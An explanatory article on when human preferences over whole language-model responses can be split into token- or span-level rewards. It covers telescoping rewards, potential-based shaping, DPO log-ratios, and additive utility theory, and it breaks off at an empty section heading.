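# When can a preference over whole AI responses be decomposed into span-level rewards?

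## What does it mean to split a preference over a response into span rewards?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. These judgements are nearly always about complete texts. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. But the model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and researchers have proposed many methods that reward single tokens, sentences or reasoning steps. A span is any consecutive piece of a response, and a span reward is a number used as the training signal for one span.

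Splitting a preference over responses into span rewards means assigning each span a number so that the numbers together account for the preference, usually by adding up to a higher total for the preferred response. Whether such numbers exist depends partly on how people judge text, but also on how much of the response each number can depend on and how much of the preference the total has to reproduce.

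### From pairs of responses to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they generate new responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model in this last step is the policy.

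Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this procedure to build InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to a prompt. They then trained the reward model on the pairs within each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs.

The link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of a response. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

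$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose a user asks whether it is fine to clean a bathroom with bleach and vinegar together. The reward model assigns 2.5 to a reply that says no and 1.5 to a reply that hedges. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks the first reply is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73% (odds of 2.7 to 1). Rewards of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference, which equals the log-odds that a person picks the first reply. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

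In the last step the policy $\pi$ is adjusted to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this step. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward for the whole response. Ouyang and colleagues call this set-up a bandit environment, after the slot machine. Lambert still lists it as the usual arrangement in the November 2026 edition.

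### Why people wanted more than one score

A response may have hundreds of tokens, and a single number at the end gives little information about which of them were responsible for it. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this a granularity mismatch, because people give feedback on whole sequences while the training loss has a term for every token. This makes the gradient (the estimate of which way to adjust the network) noisier and means that training needs more samples.

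Giving every token the same credit can also reinforce the wrong ones. In work on models that answer questions about images, *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a well-rewarded response may contain stock phrases and unsupported explanation alongside the words that answer the question, and that uniform credit reinforces all of it equally. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes how, in training with several rewards at once, the penalty for one wrong token spreads over the whole response and credit from the other rewards can outweigh it.

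Stopping an ordinary reward model halfway through a response does not reliably recover the missing detail. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models in the standard way from seven base models. The reward models picked the better of two complete responses 84 to 94% of the time, but only 48 to 60% of the time from the first half of each response, where guessing gives 50%. Standard training uses only the output at the final token, so it does not constrain what the earlier outputs mean. When Nikulkov added a training term that made every output predict the final one, accuracy at the halfway point rose to as much as 88.9%, which shows that the first half of the text already contained much of the information needed to pick the better response.

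Finer rewards can also improve results in practice. In a January 2025 update to their paper, Yang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge, when trained with finer-grained rewards, and 36.6 when trained with one reward per response. The gap is large, but it is evidence about optimization, since a training signal can speed up learning even if people's preferences over whole responses lack the structure on which the signal is based.

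### A reply with three slots

The earlier question about bleach and vinegar can illustrate that structure. Suppose every reply consists of an answer, an explanation and a warning, in that order. Each slot has two or three versions, and each version has an invented score.

| Slot | Versions and scores |
|---|---|
| Answer | "No, never mix them." (3) · "Better not." (2) · "Yes, that works well." (0) |
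| Explanation | "Vinegar makes bleach give off chlorine gas." (2) · "Both are common household cleaners." (0.5) · left out (0) |
| Warning | "If your eyes or throat burn, get into fresh air." (1) · left out (0) |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible replies and 153 pairs of replies that a person could compare. The additive claim is that eight numbers settle all 153 comparisons. Write $(a,e,w)$ for a reply with answer $a$, explanation $e$ and warning $w$. Then there are scores $u_A$, $u_E$ and $u_W$ such that

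$$(a,e,w) \succ (a',e',w') \iff u_A(a)+u_E(e)+u_W(w) > u_A(a')+u_E(e')+u_W(w').$$

Scores with this property form an additive representation of the preference.

With the scores in the table, the bare reply "No, never mix them." totals 3. The reply that says yes, then mentions the chlorine gas, then adds the warning also totals 3, though few people would call the two equally good. Lowering the score of "Yes, that works well." to −4 fixes this comparison. But whatever the scores, the formula implies that anyone who prefers the sentence about chlorine to the remark about household cleaners after "No" must also prefer it after "Yes". After "Yes", the chlorine sentence at least reveals the danger, while the remark about cleaners at least agrees with the answer before it. A real judge could prefer either one, so the formula can be wrong about people's preferences.

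### What a span reward may depend on

Each score in the table is self-contained, meaning that it depends only on the prompt, the span and the span's position in the reply. For example, the sentence about chlorine scores 2 in all six replies that contain it.

A prefix-dependent span reward may also depend on all the text before the span. The sentence about chlorine could then receive a reward of 2 after "No" and −3 after "Yes". Most token-level formulas in the literature have this form. *TIS-DPO* (2024) and *TGDPO* (2025), which train directly on preference pairs, both define the reward of a response as a sum of terms, one per token, that each depend on the token, the prompt and the preceding text. Later text cannot affect a token's reward, which is a real restriction. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) note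 that common tokens include fragments such as "Brit" and "cod", whose contribution depends on the text that follows. This is one of their reasons for rewarding longer segments instead.

The third possibility is a span reward that depends on the whole response. It suits credit assignment, which divides a response's score among its spans once the response is complete. In *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a small network predicts a weight for every token in a sentence. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the tokens' shares add up to the sentence's reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* instead runs the finished response through the model with and without a description of what a given reward measures, and assigns most of that reward's credit to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change.

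Whether a preference can be split into span rewards depends on how much context the rewards can use. If they can depend on the whole response, a split always exists, because each of the $n$ spans can receive $1/n$ of the score. If they can depend only on the span and the text before it, any numerical score for responses still has a split, but a span's value may change whenever the preceding text changes. If they must be self-contained, a split exists only for preferences that meet demanding conditions.

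These results are easy to confuse because they involve two separate questions. The first is whether a response's score can be divided among its spans, and the second is whether a span has a value of its own that carries over to other responses. If a sentence receives a share of 2 in one finished reply, that is no reason to expect it to receive 2 in another.

The sum may also have to match the preference more or less closely:

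- It may reproduce the ranking of responses, so that the better of any two replies has the higher total.
- It may reproduce the odds of choosing one over another, so that the gap between two totals equals the log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model.
- It may reproduce the ranking of policies by expected reward, so that of two models which give the 18 replies with different probabilities, the one people would rather have gets the higher average total.

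*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from the comparison of policies. It defines goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions.

### Where the sum came from

The summed reward entered RLHF before RLHF had anything to do with language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots without access to the tasks' own rewards. Contractors watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A network $\hat r$ assigned a reward to each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ in a clip $\sigma$, and the sum over the clip went into the Bradley-Terry formula:

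$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

Christiano and colleagues use the same sum in three ways in that paper. They use it to rank clips, saying that a reward function generates a set of preferences if the clip with the higher total is always preferred. In the formula above, they use it to calculate the odds that one clip is preferred over the other. They also use it to compare policies, since the agent learns to maximize the total predicted reward.

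Summing per-step rewards was a natural assumption for these tasks. The simulators' hidden rewards accumulate step by step, so a sum was correct by design for the artificial judges that Christiano and colleagues used as a comparison. The clips were also short. Unlike a single word, a robot's observation captures much of what matters about the preceding moments, because it includes positions and velocities. Even so, the Atari reward depended on the last four observations, and a footnote allows for rewards that depend on the entire sequence so far. The paper already allowed for both self-contained and prefix-dependent rewards.

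The assumption drew criticism within reinforcement learning. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that a clip's summed reward, which they call its partial return, describes human preferences poorly. In their example, every step has a reward of −1 and two clips each last two steps, so both total −2. People would surely prefer the clip that follows an optimal route to the one that wastes its moves, even though the totals are equal. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. They set it out earlier in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

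This objection has less force for text. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both segments start from the same state and end in a terminal state, and each action can lead to only one new state. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The objection still applies to comparisons between unfinished responses. In control tasks, the sum has remained the norm. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for learning rewards from preferences still closely follow the 2017 framework.

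Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, first applied this method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to choose the best of four continuations $y$ of a text $x$, and learned a single reward $r(x,y)$ for each whole continuation instead of a sum of rewards over its parts. InstructGPT also used a single reward for each whole response.

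To learn token rewards, Yang and colleagues adapted the pairwise formula from control tasks, summing over tokens instead of time steps. They noted that a sum suits a robot that should stay upright for as long as possible, but that longer texts tend to score higher if every token reward is positive. For example, a 100-token summary with a reward of 0.4 per token scores 40, while a 50-token summary with 0.6 per token scores only 30. So they also tried an average and smooth versions of the maximum and minimum as aggregation rules, the functions that turn span scores into a response score.

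In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) wrote out the token-level sum for pairs of complete responses and compared it with standard practice, in which the reward model's score arrives at the last token and every earlier token receives only a term from the drift penalty. They found standard practice contradictory because the reward treats the response as a single action, while the optimization proceeds token by token. Later that year, *TIS-DPO* explicitly assumed the sum over positions as the premise of a theorem and derived a token-level version of the Bradley-Terry model from it.

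## Can a response's score always be split if each span reward sees the text before it?

It can, whatever the score. Write $y_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ spans of a response $y$ that has $n$ spans in all. Give every partial text a number $V(x,y_{1:t})$. The choice is free, except that $V$ must equal the score $r(x,y)$ once the response is complete. Then reward each span with the change in $V$:

$$\rho_t = V(x,y_{1:t}) - V(x,y_{1:t-1}).$$

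In the sum of these rewards, every intermediate value occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses (it "telescopes"):

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \rho_t = r(x,y) - V(x).$$

$V(x)$, the value of the prompt before any response, is the same for every response to that prompt, so it drops out of every comparison between them. The total therefore reproduces the ranking of responses, the Bradley-Terry odds and the ranking of policies by expected reward.

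Take the reply about bleach that says no, mentions the chlorine gas and adds the warning, with a total score of 6. If $V(x)=0$, here are some of the ways to split it:

| V after the answer | V after the explanation | V at the end | Rewards of answer, explanation, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 6 |
| −50 | 20 | 6 | −50, 70, −14 |

The split 0, 0, 6 matches standard RLHF, which assigns the whole score at the end. The split −50, 70, −14 also adds up to 6, though it is absurd as an account of the reply. The only restriction is that replies that begin with the same spans must get the same rewards for those spans.

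This restriction is loose. There are 30 prefix-dependent rewards with which to match the scores of the 18 possible replies, made up of 3 for the answers, 9 for the explanations (three after each answer) and 18 for the warnings. An additive representation has only eight. Even after matching all 18 scores, one can still choose 12 values of $V$ freely.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes the same point about histories. If $u(h)$ is the utility of a history $h$, the reward for a further step $t$ can be $r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. Given the usual axioms of expected utility, it is trivially true that maximizing a sum of such rewards can express any goal. But each reward depends on the whole history, and a reward that depends only on the latest step requires a further axiom. This dependence is less of a practical problem for a language model, since its input already contains the text so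 far.

Prefix-dependent rewards can add up to any scores, even those of a judge who likes only poems with exactly one misspelling. The existence of such rewards is therefore no evidence that spans contribute independently. The intermediate values don't need to be accurate either. The method RED takes them from a reward model's outputs on partial responses, and its rewards would still add up to the full response's score if those outputs were close to guesses.

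### What different splits have in common

Every prefix-dependent split has this telescoping form, because the running total of any such rewards can serve as $V$, up to a constant. Two splits of the same score therefore differ only in their intermediate values. If $\Phi$ is the difference between their values, then

$$\rho'_t = \rho_t + \Phi(x,y_{1:t}) - \Phi(x,y_{1:t-1}),$$

with $\Phi = 0$ for complete responses.

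In reinforcement learning this is known as potential-based reward shaping, and $\Phi$ as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a designer can add a difference of potentials to the reward to guide a learning agent without changing the best policy, whatever the potential. Any other change, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

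*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on that paper, illustrates the danger with a bicycle. Each move earns -1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, the cyclist earns more by riding in circles forever and collecting the bonus on every lap. With potentials, moving away from the goal subtracts as much reward as moving towards it added, so the cyclist gains nothing by circling.

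Because a text only grows, it never returns to an earlier state, so any bonus that depends on the text so far is a difference of potentials, where the potential is the running total of the bonus. The potential must also be 0 at the end, and this condition can fail. If a designer adds 0.5 for every reassuring sentence, a response with four such sentences ends with a potential of 2, and the bonus can change which complete response has the highest total. Subtracting 2 at the last token would fix this.

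Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Klassen notes that it also preserves near-optimal policies, because it shifts the expected future reward of every policy by the same amount. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts from different Q-values (estimates of the total reward to come after an action). A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which leaves the learner no future reward to estimate.

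The rewards of individual spans do depend on how the score is split. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion for when this matters. Even unlimited preference data leave many reward functions possible, and the ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended use. All splits of a score lead to the same best policy, but they can give the sentence about chlorine a reward of 2, 0 or 70, so the ambiguity matters when the goal is to find out what that sentence is worth.

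### The token rewards inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In doing so it singles out one split.

The policy that maximizes the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for drift from the reference model, is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

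$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the Bradley-Terry model $Z(x)$ cancels, so DPO can fit the log-ratios to the preference pairs directly. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

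Up to this point the token terms are only a by-product of how language models assign probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues worked out what they measure. Define the value of a partial text by letting the reference model finish it in every possible way:

$$V^*(x,y_{1:t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, x, y_{1:t}\right].$$

$V^*$ is a kind of average over the finished responses, with extra weight on the high-scoring ones. When the whole score arrives at the end, a token's log-ratio is exactly the change in $V^*$ that the token causes. The rewards telescope to $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, where $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$ is constant for a given prompt.

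Rafailov and colleagues also proved that log-ratios of this form can replace any token-level reward in the Bradley-Terry model without changing the preferences it predicts, provided that the responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. This helps training because DPO can represent the best policy whatever token rewards lie behind people's choices. But those rewards cannot be recovered from the log-ratios. For example, a judge who valued the three slots of the bleach reply at 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same preferences and log-ratios as one who decided only at the end.

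### How the reference model changes the rewards

Suppose a user writes half in English and half in French, and a judge cares only that the reply stays in one language. The reply has two spans, an opening and a continuation, and scores 2 if their languages match and 0 otherwise. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the reference model opens in each language half the time.

If the reference model also continues in each language half the time, both openings have the same value:

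$$V^* = \log\left(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^0\right) \approx 1.43.$$

The prompt also has this value, so either opening receives a reward of 0. The continuation receives 0.57 for a match and −1.43 for a mismatch.

Now suppose the reference model continues in English with probability 0.9, whatever the opening. The values become

$$V^*(\text{English}) = \log(0.9e^2 + 0.1) \approx 1.91, \qquad V^*(\text{French}) = \log(0.9 + 0.1e^2) \approx 0.49.$$

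The value of the prompt is still 1.43. The English opening now receives 0.48 and the French one −0.94.

| Opening, continuation | Score | Rewards if continuations are 50% English | Rewards if continuations are 90% English | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, English | 2 | 0, 0.57 | 0.48, 0.09 | 0.57 |
| English, French | 0 | 0, −1.43 | 0.48, −1.91 | −1.43 |
| French, English | 0 | 0, −1.43 | −0.94, −0.49 | −1.43 |
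| French, French | 2 | 0, 0.57 | −0.94, 1.51 | 0.57 |

The judge's preferences are the same in both cases and treat the two languages alike. The French opening scores badly only because the reference model usually spoils the reply after it. The −0.94 is therefore wrong as an estimate of the judge's view of French. It is still correct as a guide to training, because the drift penalty discourages moving the policy away from the reference model's habits, and the best policy now opens in English about 80% of the time.

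The sign of a token reward can mislead in the same way. On average over the tokens that the reference model would write, the log-ratio can never be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. In the example, the two openings average −0.23. Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to explain why the log-ratios of preferred responses often fall during DPO training. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, which makes the responses typical of what it writes.

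No self-contained scores could reproduce the judge's ranking, because the English opening has to score higher than the French one when an English continuation follows and lower when a French one does. Token log-ratios can easily reproduce it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a far harder case of the same kind. The responses were routes through a network of points, correct only if they visited every point once and returned to the start, so whether a point belonged in its place depended on the others. The log-ratios of a one-billion-parameter model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

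The same researchers found that log-ratios depend heavily on exact wording. They trained log-ratio and ordinary reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chat responses, starting from six language models. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the log-ratio models usually ranked them less accurately than the ordinary models, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code. In their analysis, raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. If a whole response's score carries over this poorly to new wording, there is little reason to expect a single token's score to carry over well.

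### Do the log-ratios pick out the right tokens?

Most of the evidence here comes from single examples. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a "management" position instead of an entry-level one. A 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model flagged the erroneous tokens and gave the other tokens similar rewards in both summaries. This comes close to testing whether token rewards carry over from one response to another, and the result was favourable, but they describe it as an early qualitative sign.

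DPO's token rewards were less accurate in other examples. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of responses in which DPO gave nearly the same reward to every token, marking down a few errors, such as a wrong "13", but missing subtler differences between the two responses. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows a DPO model giving positive rewards to an answer in full capitals, when the prompt had asked for a capital first letter only, and to a wrong answer to a counting question. The examples in both papers were chosen to present an improved method, so they cannot show how common such errors are.

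The token rewards also change during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the tokens with the largest log-ratios partway through training had only limited overlap with those at the end. In a separate run with learned token weights, the overlap between the top 20% of tokens early on and at the end was 33.6%. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the log-ratio more modestly, as the policy's local deviation from the reference model. The algebra supports that description without any assumption about what people value.

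### Training on token rewards

Several methods train models on such rewards, with good results. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) introduced Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They trained a DPO model on UltraFeedback, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that already followed instructions. They then trained the policy with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and rewarded every token with the DPO model's log-ratio. At the last token, they added the score of a small reward model.

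On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, RTO had a length-corrected win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO and 17.4% for DPO. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues changed when the rewards arrived. The win rates below correct for the judge's bias toward long or elaborately formatted answers.

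| When the rewards arrive | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All at the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| At every token (RTO) | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| At every token, with the DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Moving the rewards from the last token to every token raised the win rate by six points on AlpacaEval 2 and seven on Arena-Hard. The version with the subtraction removes the DPO model's contribution to the total, so a complete response's total reward is exactly the small reward model's score. The token rewards are then pure potential-based shaping and cannot change which policy is best, yet the results are about as good as RTO's. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from shaping. A preference with many interactions could benefit in the same way, because shaping works for any score.

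They also prove how large the benefit can be in principle. With $A$ possible tokens and $H$ positions, a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. Suppose instead that each token's reward is its log-probability under a strong model, and that this model gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. The learner can then abandon a beginning as soon as its probability falls below that level, so it needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ tries. With two possible tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, it needs at most four tries instead of eight. If the same total reward were given only at the last token, it would express the same preferences, but the learner might again have to try all eight responses.

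*TGDPO* uses token rewards as weights in the DPO loss. It trains a DPO model, computes each token's log-ratio $\hat r$, and then trains again with each token's term weighted by $1 + \alpha \hat r$ in the preferred response and $1 - \alpha \hat r$ in the rejected one, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rewards affect the weights. In four settings with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, this beat DPO by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard and by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.

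The quality of the token rewards hardly mattered. Two DPO models scored 26.7% and 30.4% on Arena-Hard, but training with token rewards from either gave 34.3%. The weighted terms also no longer add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, and the derivation drops another term that can differ between the two responses. So the gain does not depend on a sum that reproduces the odds of people's choices, and may have more to do with stability. When training continued until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while the weighted version stayed at 43.9%.

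Zhou and colleagues obtained token rewards without a DPO model. They prompted a language model for a better version of an answer and then for a worse one, and compared the probability of each token in the original answer under each prompt. The rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Their method, T-REG, keeps the DPO loss on whole responses and adds a term that moves the policy's log-ratios towards these rewards. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. With Gemma-2-9B, the gains were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 points.

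When Zhou and colleagues used DPO log-ratios in place of the prompted rewards, the Llama model scored 49.8% and 36.9%, still above plain DPO. Two quite different sets of token rewards both helped, which would be odd if the method worked by finding the one true value of each token. The choice of rewards changed the Arena-Hard score by 3.4 points, so some token rewards are better training signals than others. It is harder to establish whether they are also more accurate, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare only whole responses, and Zhou and colleagues knew of no benchmark for token rewards.

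## What must hold for a ranking to come from a sum of self-contained span scores?

A self-contained score can't change with the surrounding text, so sums of these scores, unlike sums of prefix-dependent rewards, can't reproduce every ranking. Around 1960, economists and mathematical psychologists worked out which rankings sums of self-contained scores can reproduce. Their theorems apply to anything made of parts that come in different versions, including text.

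Write $X_i$ for the set of versions of span $i$, and $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for a response with $n$ spans. $x \succsim y$ means that the judge likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $x \sim y$ means that the judge likes them equally. In this notation, an additive representation is a set of functions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ such that

$$x \succsim y \iff \sum_{i=1}^n u_i(x_i) \ge \sum_{i=1}^n u_i(y_i).$$

The judge's preferences must at least form a ranking. If the judge prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, no way of scoring the three responses can reproduce those choices.

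### Preferential independence

When two responses share a span, a sum gives both of them the same number for it. Replacing that span in both responses therefore can't change which has the higher total, and the same goes for any group of shared spans. Let $a$ and $b$ be two ways of filling some group of slots, and $c$ and $d$ two ways of filling the rest. An additive representation requires

$$(a,c) \succsim (b,c) \iff (a,d) \succsim (b,d).$$

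If this holds for every choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the group is preferentially independent of the other slots.

Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) gives the example of a diner who wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's dinner is steak. Similarly, a judge who dislikes repeated words prefers "fast" to "quick" only if the previous sentence used "quick".

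It isn't enough to check each slot on its own. Suppose $x_1$ measures how well the answer fits the question, $x_2$ the detail in the explanation and $x_3$ the clarity of the warning, and the judge ranks responses by

$$U = x_1 x_2 + x_3,$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ always positive. Raising any one of the three always raises $U$, so each slot is preferentially independent of the other two. Now compare a detailed explanation without a warning, $(x_2,x_3)=(2,0)$, with a thin explanation and a clear warning, $(1,2)$.

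| Fit of the answer | U with (2, 0) | U with (1, 2) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Thin explanation, clear warning |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Detailed explanation, no warning |

The order reverses when the answer improves, because a better answer makes detail worth more. The explanation and the warning, taken as a pair, are therefore not independent of the answer, so no sum of self-contained scores can reproduce this ranking. A developer who checked only that improving a span always improves the response would miss this.

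A response with $n$ slots has $2^n-2$ groups of slots to check, which is 6 for three slots and 30 for five, but $n$ checks are enough, one for each slot. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, requires that if two responses share a span, replacing it with the same new span in both leaves their order unchanged. If this holds in every slot, one can replace a larger group of shared spans one at a time without changing the order.

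### Debreu's theorem

Any sum satisfies preferential independence. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that the converse nearly holds too when there are three or more slots. The theorem, which appeared in print in 1960, needs the following:

- The judge can rank every combination in $X_1 \times \dots \times X_n$, so any version of one span can occur with any versions of the others.
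- At least three slots matter to the judge.
- Every group of slots is preferentially independent of the rest.
- The versions of each span form a connected space, and the ranking is continuous.

Connected means, roughly, that the versions don't fall into separate clusters. Amounts of money are connected, but a list of three sentences is not. Continuous means that a small enough change to a response never reverses a strict preference. (Debreu also assumed separability, a technical condition that later authors showed to be unnecessary.) Under these conditions the ranking has an additive representation with continuous functions $u_i$.

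The scores are also nearly unique. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ represent the same ranking, then

$$v_i(x_i) = a\,u_i(x_i) + b_i, \qquad a>0,$$

with the same $a$ for every slot but a separate $b_i$ for each. All slots share a unit, and each has its own zero point. It therefore makes sense to say that turning a hedge into a plain "no" is worth twice as much as adding a warning. It makes no sense to say that a warning has a positive score, unless one has first fixed the score for leaving it out.

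The sum has to match only the ranking, so a formula that looks far from additive may still qualify. If a judge multiplies two positive qualities, $U = x_1x_2$, then $\log x_1 + \log x_2$ ranks responses in the same order. (Whether that sum would also rank policies correctly by their average reward is a separate matter.)

### Double cancellation

With only two slots, preferential independence isn't enough. For example, suppose each reply to the question about bleach and vinegar consists of an answer and an explanation, and a judge ranks the nine possible replies from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

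| | No explanation | "Both are common household cleaners." | "Vinegar makes bleach give off chlorine gas." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that works well." | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| "Better not." | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| "No, never mix them." | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so both slots are preferentially independent. Yet no sum fits. Write $u$ for the scores of the answers and $v$ for those of the explanations. "Better not." on its own (3) beats "Yes" with the remark about cleaners (2), so

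$$u(\text{better not}) + v(\text{none}) > u(\text{yes}) + v(\text{cleaners}).$$

"No" with the remark about cleaners (8) beats "Better not." with the chlorine sentence (7), so

$$u(\text{no}) + v(\text{cleaners}) > u(\text{better not}) + v(\text{chlorine}).$$

Adding the inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

$$u(\text{no}) + v(\text{none}) > u(\text{yes}) + v(\text{chlorine}).$$

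A bare "No" would have to beat "Yes" with the chlorine sentence, but the judge ranks them 5 and 6. This ranking could be reasonable. Perhaps the chlorine sentence matters most to the judge when the answer is wrong, because then nothing else reveals the danger.

This table violates double cancellation, which requires that for any answers $a_1,a_2,a_3$ and explanations $b_1,b_2,b_3$, if $(a_2,b_1) \succsim (a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_3,b_2) \succsim (a_2,b_3)$, then $(a_3,b_1) \succsim (a_1,b_3)$. The version with ties in place of all three preferences is the Thomsen condition.

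A violation rules out an exact sum, but an approximate one may still be useful. For example, scores of 0, 2 and 5.5 for the answers and 0, 1 and 4 for the explanations reproduce 35 of the 36 comparisons in the table.

Fishburn shows that a violation can be hard to see from a formula. The score $x_1x_2 + x_1^{x_2}$ rises with both variables when $x_1$ is 1, 2 or 3 and $x_2$ is 1, 3 or 5. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4, and the pairs (1, 5) and (3, 1) both score 6. If the ranking came from a sum, (2, 5) and (3, 3) would also have to tie, but they score 42 and 36.

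### Building the scores step by step

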